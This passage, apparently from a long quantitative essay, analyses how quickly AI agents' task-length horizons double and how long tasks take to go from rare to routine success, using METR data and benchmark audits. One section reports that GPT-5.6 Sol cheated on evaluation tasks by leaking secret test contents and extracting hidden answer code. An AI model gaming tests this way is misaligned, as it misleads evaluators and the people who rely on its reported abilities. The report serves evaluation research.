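Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recommend considering pass@k and pass^k together, as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on performance. These bounds move further apart as k grows, so they mean little unless k is given. *BizAgentBench* (2026), another test of business tasks, reports that GPT-6 Sol's success rate falls from 61.3% in one run to 40.0% when it must succeed in all three runs. The second figure is not directly comparable with Astra's 46.9% on Li and colleagues' tasks, because Astra had to succeed 20 times in a row. The rules also differ, since an agent passes in *BizAgentBench* only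 if it follows the required process as well as reaching the goal.

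## How fast the horizon grows

Most of the figures in months given so far assume that the best agents' horizon doubles every four months. Published estimates of the doubling time range from about three to seven months, depending mainly on which years they cover. For the average task of a given length, the shortest estimate implies that the transition takes under two years, and the longest implies more than four.

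### Fitting a doubling time

METR takes the models that were the best available when they were released and fits a straight line by least squares to the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against its release date. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and its reciprocal is the doubling time in days. To get an interval for the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and repeated the fit each time.

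The estimated doubling time for models released from 2019 to early 2025 is 207 days. Starting from a later year gives a shorter doubling time, because growth has sped up. On METR's newer suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which is 4.1 doublings of 5.7 months each. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is another 2.4 doublings of 3.7 months each (computed).

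When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods on both suites, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two suites agree in the first row partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other rows the new suite gives faster growth, although most of the models are the same. Its tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. For a transition of 7.3 doublings, switching to the new suite shortens the estimate from 40 months to 31 (computed), so a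 good part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

Trends fitted to shorter, more recent periods are more up to date but rest on fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025, and they expressed low confidence in a trend based on those alone. Still, o3 was further above their long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the faster growth has continued with later models.

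Three estimates from the spring of 2026 put the horizon's doubling time at about four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated 4 to 4.5 months in April. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in May, and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in June. These estimates rely on METR's measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

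The November 2026 evidence gives no reason to abandon that figure. Newsroom America reports that METR's new evaluations found some capabilities still improving exponentially, though models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% change would move the 29-month estimate by about three months.

### The estimate at four speeds

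The next table gives the transition time in months, calculated from each combination of doubling time and number of doublings. The 122-day column corresponds to the four-month doubling time.

| Doublings needed, N | 207 days (2019–2025) | 131 days (since 2023) | 122 days (later readings) | 89 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 (average task, logistic curve) | 50 | 31 | 29 | 21 |
| 4.9 (one task, using Moss's spread of difficulty) | 33 | 21 | 20 | 14 |
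| 4.45 (constant hazard) | 30 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| 2.3 (one task, from Zhao's repeated runs) | 16 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The estimate depends more on the number of doublings than on their speed. It falls by a factor of 3.2 from the top row to the bottom, and by a factor of 2.3 from the slowest column to the fastest. The two middle columns are the best supported, and their estimates differ by at most two months. The 95% interval for the 131-day figure gives a wider range, 26 to 39 months for the average task (computed).

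For work unlike METR's tasks, the slowest column may be the safer choice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found faster recent growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI could easily have missed a change because it had only about a year of earlier data.

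### A change of speed partway through

A transition of two or three years can outlast the trend that a forecaster began with. If the horizon doubles every D₁ months for the first T months and every D₂ months after that, the first period contributes T/D₁ doublings, and the rest happen at the new speed:

transition time = T + (N − T/D₁) × D₂.

Anthropic may have gone through such a change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's recent progress with its earlier pace. A benchmark index of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic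 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Suppose a task reaches 10% success while the horizon is doubling every four months, and a year later the horizon starts to grow 1.9 times as fast. The horizon completes 3 of the 7.3 required doublings in the first year. The other 4.3 take 2.1 months each, so the whole transition takes 21 months, compared with 29 at a constant four-month doubling time. The ends of METR's interval give 18 and 23 months. If growth instead slows back to one doubling every 207 days after the first year, the remaining doublings take 29 months and the whole transition takes 41 (all computed).

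A speed-up also makes the second half of the transition shorter than the first. In the 21-month case, success takes 13 months to climb from 10% to 50% and less than eight more to reach 90% (computed). Doubling the first half to estimate the whole transition would put routine success nearly six months too late.

Kwa and colleagues expected more training on agent tasks, and eventually the automation of AI research, to speed up the trend, but thought limits on the growth of computing power could slow it. Companies could also choose to slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If no better agent appeared for six months, every transition under way would take six months longer.

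### Four trajectories with the same past

The horizon has a single doubling time only if it grows exponentially. In his February 2026 reanalysis, Moss tested whether it does by fitting four trajectories to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In the first, ability rises in a straight line over time, so the horizon grows exponentially. In the second and third, ability accelerates, following a quadratic curve and a power law respectively. In the fourth, ability levels off.

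All four trajectories fit the data about equally well. Each had an average squared error of 0.067 in predicting successes and failures, and they had nearly the same score for predicting unseen data. But they diverge sharply after 2025. Agents eventually reach a horizon of one month in the first three trajectories, but almost never do in the fourth.

Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and that some of these curves would probably fit the early models badly. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves remained about as hard to tell apart, but the longer record showed a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

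METR defends its exponential on similar grounds. The exponential fit the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-curve, which eventually flattens, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but growth could still follow one.

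The four trajectories describe the same past, so their disagreement hardly matters for a transition that has already finished, but a transition that starts today falls entirely in the years where they diverge. The table below shows the effect of a simpler version of this disagreement, in which each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before. The 10% decrease is close to the change between the two stretches from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The one-hour task reaches 10% success when a doubling takes four months, and the 40-hour task reaches 10% success 5.3 doublings later. All the figures are for a transition of 7.3 doublings.

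| Each doubling takes | One-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 months | 12 months |
| The same time | 29 months | 29 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 40 months | 67 months |

The rule that a task's length affects when the transition happens, but not how long it takes, therefore holds only if the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate. If growth keeps accelerating, week-long tasks will go from rare to routine success much faster than hour-long ones did. If growth keeps slowing, week-long tasks could take more than five years.

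### Ability without human time

Doublings of the horizon also represent slightly different amounts of progress, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for agents, as Nguyen and Fithian found. When they accounted for this, the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, mostly from the GPT-4 era, changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

An ability score avoids the problem because it isn't measured in minutes. It comes from the Rasch model, a standard way of scoring exams, in which the log-odds of success are the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Both can be estimated from the record of who passed what, without timing people on the tasks. Suppose agent A finishes an easy task in 80% of runs and a hard one in 20%, for log-odds of +1.39 and −1.39. Agent B finishes the easy task in 95% of runs, for log-odds of +2.94, so its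 ability is 1.56 higher than A's. Under the model, B's log-odds on the hard task are also 1.56 higher, at +0.17, which is a success rate of 54% (computed).

Nguyen and Fithian's version uses human time as a clue to each task's difficulty but never converts an agent's ability back into minutes. The rescaled scores match METR's horizons (R² = 0.996) more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model do. They suggest this is because the flat stretch covers a small part of the scale, while an agent's ability depends on its results on every task. METR's doubling time is therefore a good measure of how fast ability rises.

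Human time also cancels out of the transition time, which depends only on the monthly rise in log-odds. Suppose timing errors stretch the scale so that each true doubling of task length looks like two. The horizon then seems to double every two months instead of four, but the success curve also looks half as steep, so a task needs 14.6 doublings instead of 7.3. The transition still takes 29 months (computed).

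On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They suspected that the people who estimated how long the repairs take had underestimated the easiest ones most, which would make the range of repair times look wider than it is. Multiplying 70 days by 7.3 doublings gives 17 months (computed), but this would be too short if the success curve for the repairs is flatter than the one used to get 7.3 doublings. This is a reason to take the doubling time and the slope of the success curve from the same tasks.

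The relationship between human time and difficulty could also change for longer tasks. The longest tasks in METR's suite take humans about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levels off again for tasks that take, say, two to five days, the measured horizon could jump from two days to five with little improvement in the agents.

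### The pace of real research work

OpenAI's internal records provide a way to check how fast the horizon grows without relying on METR's tasks. A November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

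The first group's log-odds of success rose by 0.15 a month and the second's by 0.18. At those rates, going from 10% to 90% success would take 29 and 24 months (computed). The 29-month estimate for METR's tasks is also based on a gain of 0.15 a month, so the two sources agree closely, even though METR's are self-contained benchmark tasks and the other source's are everyday work at an AI company.

The match could be partly luck. OpenAI's success rates are estimates, seven months is a short period, and the tasks in October differed from those in March. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the figures understate progress on any fixed set of tasks. The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models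 to users.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, interprets OpenAI's data much more pessimistically. It argues that the 80% horizon on the company's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening.

Both readings can be right, because the success curve seems to have flattened. A logistic curve through the two groups of tasks puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 (all computed). These lengths are well outside the range of the two groups, so they are very rough, but they show how agents can make normal progress on tasks of several hours while the length they handle reliably hardly changes. If the flattening continues, the last part of a transition, from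 50% to 90%, will take longer than the first part suggests.

### Forecasts for eight-hour tasks

The trend and expert opinion disagree most clearly about tasks that take a working day. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings longer, which takes under six months at a four-month doubling time (computed). If the trend continues, agents will reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks before the end of 2026. The METR note on modelling choices suggests that agents may be closer to that level than the chart shows, since errors in human times tend to make 80% horizons look too short.

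The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, when AI would reach this level. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

A slower trend can't explain the difference by itself. Even at 207 days per doubling, 1.4 doublings take only nine months. The 80% horizon would have to double once every 19 months to reach the required length in mid-2028, or once every 37 months to reach it in mid-2030 (both computed). METR has never measured growth that slow. Outdated information doesn't explain much either. A forecaster who knew only the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026, would still have predicted early 2027 by extrapolating at four months per doubling (computed).

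More likely, the forecasters had harder tasks in mind. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Agents improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness seems to delay the shift from rare to routine success more than it prolongs it. The judgment tasks in METR's November evaluations are an extreme case. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

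OpenAI's figures suggest that this delay is about ten months. On METR's tasks, a typical success curve through Mythos Preview's 80% horizon gives about 70% success for work of four to eight hours, while OpenAI's agents managed 35% in October. That gap is equivalent to making the tasks about five and a half times as long, and closing it takes ten months at the usual rate of 0.15 a month (computed). Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI counts human hours. If its estimates assume researchers who already know the code, the tasks would take longer on METR's scale, which is based on skilled people new to the code.

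If the log-odds of success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks keep rising by 0.15 to 0.18 a month, the success rate will reach 80% between September and December 2027 (computed). That is about a year later than METR's trend implies and close to the superforecasters' forecast of 2028. The experts' forecast of 2030 would require something more, such as a marked slowdown or a standard that even research work inside an AI company doesn't represent.

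## Noise that stretches, shifts or hides the transition

Task lengths, success rates and horizons all contain errors. Errors that flatten the fitted success curve make the transition from rare to routine success look longer than it is. Errors in the horizon make the transition look earlier or later without changing its estimated length. With few runs or some faulty tasks, it is hard to tell when success has reached 10% or 90%.

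### How errors in human times flatten the curve

Most single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and most estimates by researchers fall within a factor of four. METR calculated the first figure from how far people's times spread around the average on tasks that several people had completed. It calculated the second from tasks that a researcher had estimated before anyone was timed on them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the task lengths in Time Horizon 1.1 are estimates.

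Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and the typical slope of 0.87, and that only a third of the tasks have the right label. Another third really take a quarter of the labelled time, and the rest take four times as long. This is about as much noise as METR found in researchers' estimates. The agent's success rates would look like this (all computed):

| Labelled length | Success rate if all labels were right | Success rate with these errors |
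|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 27% |

The errors don't cancel out, even though as many labels are too long as too short. Among the "four-hour" tasks, the agent does 27 percentage points better on those that really take one hour than on those that really take four, but only 15 points worse on those that really take 16, because its success rate can't fall much further. Among the "15-minute" tasks, the losses outweigh the gains because its success rate can't rise much further. A curve fitted to the last column has a slope of 0.71 instead of 0.87, which gives 8.9 doublings, or 36 months, instead of 7.3 doublings, or 29 months. The mislabeling doesn't change the agent's ability, so a task that truly takes four hours would still need only 7.3 doublings.

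Only far larger errors in task length could flatten a curve completely. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI responses to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task. Success fell only a quarter as steeply with task length as in their refit of Kwa and colleagues' data. They calculated that errors in task lengths could explain the difference only if the median error were a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausible. On METR's tasks, the median error is about a factor of 1.7 for a single timing and 2.0 for an estimate (computed).

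### Adding noise in order to remove it

METR used a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate") to estimate what the horizons would be without errors in the task lengths, since nobody knows the true lengths. It added extra random errors to the task lengths and refitted the curves, using 200 altered datasets for each amount of noise. It then extended the trend in the horizons backwards, past the noise level of the real data, to zero noise.

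For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction shortens the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and lengthens the 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes. The two horizons move closer together, so the corrected curve is steeper and the transition takes fewer doublings. METR also corrected some of its alternative fits. The table below converts the results to doublings and months (all computed, with a four-month doubling time):

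| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | Doublings before correction | Doublings after correction | Months after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 10.7 | 8.2 | 33 |
| Logistic, own slope, 99.5% ceiling | 9.9 | 7.3 | 29 |
| Weibull | 9.0 | 6.7 | 27 |
| Logistic, common slope | 7.6 | 7.6 | 30 |

The correction removes much of the disagreement between the curves, narrowing the range of estimates from 30–43 months to 27–33 months. The common slope hardly changes, perhaps because it depends on all the models' results, not only those of a model near the limit of the suite.

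However, the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise to Opus 4.6's data as they probably already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by as much as 150%. For leading models, METR could not rule out a correction anywhere from zero to a 60% cut in the 50% horizon, or from zero to a 50% increase in the 80% horizon. Applying both ranges together to Opus 4.6's slope would give anywhere from 4.6 to 10.7 doublings (computed).

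In a simpler test, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. This shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and affected their 80% horizons less. If the 80% horizon didn't change, the number of doublings would fall by about 0.5 to 0.7 (computed). Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few long tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't explain their results.

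The right correction also depends on how the errors arise. If people's times scatter around a task's true length (classical error), the longest recorded times will mostly be overestimates. If a researcher instead gives a group of tasks the same typical length, the true lengths scatter around that label (Berkson error). SIMEX assumes classical error, and Zhao showed with a simple example that it overcorrects for Berkson errors. His measure of the steepness for a single task came out 5.5% too low when the noise was as large as that in a single timing, and 9.9% too low when it was as large as that in an estimate. Adding noise increases the measured value under both types of error, so the SIMEX results can't be used to tell which type is present.

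Classical error stretches the scale of task lengths, which inflates the number of doublings in the transition. It also makes the horizon seem to grow too fast, which partly offsets the extra doublings, so the error distorts the transition time less than the number of doublings. METR found that noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction lowers the end of the trend and leaves the beginning where it was. This raises the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 from 4.6 months to 5.0. With Opus 4.6's own slope, the correction cuts the number of doublings by 23% but shortens the transition by only 16%, from 49 months to 41 (all computed).

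### Failures on easy tasks

Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve, because the logistic formula gives such failures almost no probability. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs on some easy tasks. That result is about 39 times as probable under a curve that predicts 90% success as under one that predicts 99.9% (computed). A few such failures can therefore change the slope more than many ordinary results on longer tasks.

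With a 12-hour horizon and the typical slope, an agent should fail a one-minute task about once in 300 runs. With Opus 4.6's fitted slope of 0.59, it should fail about once in 50 (computed). The flatter curve accounts for the failures on easy tasks, but it also has to be flatter at every other task length. Results on long tasks do little to prevent this, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours.

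Failures on short tasks can lengthen the estimated transition. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the transition took at most 6.9 doublings, or 28 months, instead of 43 (computed). The model's 50% horizon also fell by a quarter, even though the change only turned failures into successes. No other model's 50% horizon fell by much when METR made the same change.

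An agent might make a careless mistake in one run out of a hundred, whatever the length of the task. These failures are real, but they don't show that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A 99% ceiling on success describes them better than a flat slope does, and it adds only about 0.2 doublings to the transition (computed).

### The penalty on steep slopes

METR's software also made the curves too flat until March 2026, because it penalized steep slopes. It balanced how well each curve matched the data against the square of the curve's slope, a common way to stop a model from fitting noise too closely. METR gave the data a weight of 10 relative to the penalty, which was low enough for the penalty to affect the results. The current version uses a weight of 100,000, so the penalty has no practical effect.

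A flatter curve also changes the 50% horizon, because the fit must still match the agent's overall number of successes. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and flattening the curve lowers the predicted success rate on them, so the fitted horizon lengthens to offset this. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so flattening raises the predicted success rate and the fitted horizon shortens.

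The correction's largest cut to a 50% horizon was 20%, for a recent model. That cut reduces the number of doublings by about 1.0, or four months, even before counting the increase in the 80% horizon (computed). The penalty had also made the trend look slightly too fast, which offset part of the effect on the transition time, as with classical timing errors.

### Errors that change only the date

An error that scales every horizon equally changes the date of a transition but not its length. An error of a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, which is four months at the usual pace.

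METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Thomas Kwa writes in a METR note that he doesn't know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a difference equivalent to 3.6 months of progress (computed). The full 95% interval is wider, running from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the original suite, which leaves the date uncertain by 14 months (computed). On METR's newer suite, which has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, the interval is 170 to 729 minutes, which reduces the uncertainty to about 8 months (computed).

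Uncertainty about the task's length also makes the dates uncertain. If a researcher has estimated the length, both dates could be about 12 months too early or too late, given the noise METR measured. If two people have completed the task, this falls to about 6 months (both computed, as 95% ranges). Conventions for calculating the length matter less. Kwa notes that using the ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would increase task lengths by about 25%, which would move the dates by little more than a month (computed).

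### One model, three horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is the most extreme case of an uncertain horizon. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests were checking. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

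| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Months later than in the first row (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | – |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 11 |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given | at least 18 |

The last column shows how much later a trend that doubles every four months would reach each horizon. The gap between the first and last rows is at least 4.6 doublings. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

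METR usually counts a run that passes the tests by cheating as a failure, which makes sense for someone who wants the task done. But this probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving these runs out isn't a good solution either, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

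An error this large in one model's horizon can also distort the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. If GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours in June, growth had stopped, and if it was over 270 hours, the horizon had been doubling about once a month (computed). Neither is plausible, so a doubling time that depends heavily on this one model would be unreliable.

### Too few long tasks

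GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is so sensitive partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reports. Succeeding on one more would raise an agent's success rate on these long tasks by 20 percentage points.

A 12-hour horizon can depend on a few tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would move the date by three months (computed). Almost all the difference came from four research engineering problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on these in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 86%, 100% and 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects the model is simply very good at optimisation problems.

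Measurements also change when METR repeats them. When it moved to a larger task suite, GPT-5's horizon changed by the equivalent of 2.5 months of progress and GPT-4's by up to 4.9 months. When it kept the same tasks and changed only the software that runs the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, each equivalent to about 2 months of progress (all figures in months are computed).

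These errors affect the measured duration when someone calculates a doubling time from just two models. If each horizon has an independent error of up to a factor of two, the number of doublings between the two models could be wrong by 1.4, or nearly six months of progress (computed). The real error is probably smaller, because the models attempt the same tasks, and a suite that overstates one model's horizon tends to overstate the other's. Fitting a trend through a dozen models reduces the error further.

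Averaging doesn't help if the error grows with task length. Kwa and colleagues found in a sensitivity analysis that random timing errors barely affect the trend. Kwa argues that even errors related to task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. But his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that researchers have only estimated the length of most of the longest tasks. If they systematically overestimate those lengths, they will inflate newer models' horizons but not older models', and METR will have overstated the acceleration in 2025. For example, halving Opus 4.6's horizon would increase the doubling time since GPT-4 from 4.6 to 5.2 months, and a transition of 7.3 doublings would take 38 months instead of 33 (computed).

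### What eight runs can show

Testing one task directly doesn't require a fitted curve, but with only a few runs it may be hard to see where the transition starts and ends. An agent with a 10% chance of success fails all eight runs 43% of the time (0.9^8), and an agent with a 90% chance succeeds in all eight just as often. With six runs, the number METR's results page describes, each of these results happens 53% of the time.

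An agent that fails eight runs in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 31%, and one that succeeds in eight in a row could have a rate as low as 69% (95% confidence, one-sided). If the task takes 20 months to go from 10% to 90%, the first agent may already be more than six months into the transition, and the second may still have more than six months to go. When the true rate is 10%, an agent needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row (all figures computed).

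Repeated runs are even less informative about the average task of a given length, because runs on the same task usually have the same result. At the level of agreement Zhao measured for leading models, eight runs on one task give about as much information about the average as 1.3 runs on separate tasks. METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more would therefore measure a true average success rate of 10% only to within about nine percentage points either way (both figures computed), which is barely enough to show whether a transition has started on tasks this long.

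### Tasks that can't be solved

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a server crash or a test that rejects a correct answer. If 5% of runs fail this way, success is capped at 95%, and the transition lengthens by about one doubling, to 33 months. It then lengthens quickly, to 39 months at 8% and 44 months at 9%. At 10%, success can no longer become routine (all computed).

Two coding benchmarks show that faults on this scale are common. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repairs that engineers had already checked for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 repairs that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each repair, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 repairs, or 16% of the whole benchmark (computed).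 One repair's tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. Another's tests checked fixes for three bugs, though the instructions described only one.

If all 82 repairs were impossible, no agent could score above 84% (computed). But some agents passed faulty repairs because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the software's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the instructions didn't ask for it. Such memories raise an agent's score without making it better at new repairs.

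OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found faults in 27% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks through automated review and in 34% through human review. Yet the best model scored 80.3%, above the 66% to 73% maximum if every faulty task were unsolvable (computed). Some faults make tasks easier. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass.

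Tests that are too lenient also lengthen the apparent transition. If 5% of runs pass without a real solution, the average success rate reaches 10% nearly five months too early but reaches 90% at almost the right time, so the transition again appears to take about 33 months instead of 29. If more than 10% pass this way, success never appears rare. Both results are computed.

METR's suite has had similar problems. In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. METR hasn't published an estimate of how many faults remain.

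Faulty tasks and unreliable infrastructure affect the success rate on a single task differently. If 5% of the tasks are broken, the average success rate can't rise above 95%, but success on each sound task can still approach 100%. If servers crash in 5% of all runs, the success rate on every task can't exceed 95%.

### The combined range

The transition time is the number of doublings times the doubling time, so its uncertainty depends on both. For the average task of a given length, published results support between 5 and 10.7 doublings. The lower figure is close to what a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.9 gives, and the higher one comes from Opus 4.6's own uncorrected slope. A reasonable range for the doubling time is from 3 months, METR's estimate for models released since 2024, to 5.3 months, the upper end of its 95% interval for models released since 2023.

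To combine them, assume that each range is a 95% interval, that the errors are independent, and that both quantities follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The middle values are then 7.3 doublings and 4.0 months, which gives 29 months. On a logarithmic scale, the two ranges extend 0.380 and 0.285 either side of the middle. Independent errors add as squares:

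√(0.380² + 0.285²) ≈ 0.475.

Since e^0.475 is about 1.6, the 95% range for the transition time runs from 29 / 1.6 to 29 × 1.6, or **18 to 47 months**. The 50% range is 25 to 34 months (all computed). Multiplying the two lowest values together and the two highest together would give a wider range, 15 to 57 months, but both errors would have to be at their limits in the same direction.

The number of doublings accounts for nearly two-thirds of the combined uncertainty (computed). Better measurements of how steeply success falls with task length would therefore narrow the range more than better measurements of the trend.

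The errors are probably not independent, because anything that flattens the curve by stretching task lengths also makes the horizon seem to double faster. Mertens and colleagues found an extreme example of this in their workers' tasks. The length that AI models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks, but the curve is so flat that going from 10% to 90% success would take about 54 doublings, or 12 years. Combining their doubling time with METR's 7.3 doublings would give 20 months, which is wrong for both sets of tasks (all computed). For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

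If the errors in the two inputs have a correlation of −0.5, the range narrows to 21–41 months (computed). There is no good estimate of the correlation, so the wider range is safer.

Calling the result a 95% range is also a judgment, since the inputs were chosen from published estimates and don't come from a single statistical model. The range covers errors in measuring the recent past but not a future change of pace, such as a return to the slower average growth of 2019 to 2025.

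## Fixed tasks followed across successive models

The transition times so far were calculated by multiplying a number of doublings by a doubling time. A more direct test is to give one task to successive models and see how quickly the success rate rises. If the task follows METR's average curve, its log-odds of success should rise by about 0.15 a month, and going from 10% to 90% should take 29 months. If a single task has a steeper curve, the same rise should take between 9 and 20 months. The few published records of single tasks mostly show even faster changes, though there are reasons to think they aren't typical.

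### Six public tasks, 73 days apart

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days later. Opus 4.5 finished 28 of METR's 34 public tasks in every run, and METR compared the two models on the other six. The last three columns below are computed from METR's time horizons of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a difference of 1.17 doublings.

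| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Prediction, average curve | Prediction, 20-month transition | Prediction, 9-month transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model trained by reinforcement learning (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 (HCAST) | 0% | 83% | – | – | – |
| Rust programming contests (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% | 40% | 49% | 76% |
| Small scaling law (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% | 40% | 49% | 76% |
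| Repair of a model's embedding (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% | 67% | 74% | 90% |
| "Which does worse" (HCAST) | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |

The curves cannot predict from a measured rate of 0%, because its log-odds are undefined. If Opus 4.5's true rate on those tasks was 10%, the three predictions for Opus 4.6 would be 18%, 24% and 51% (computed). Five of the six tasks therefore improved by more than the steepest curve predicts.

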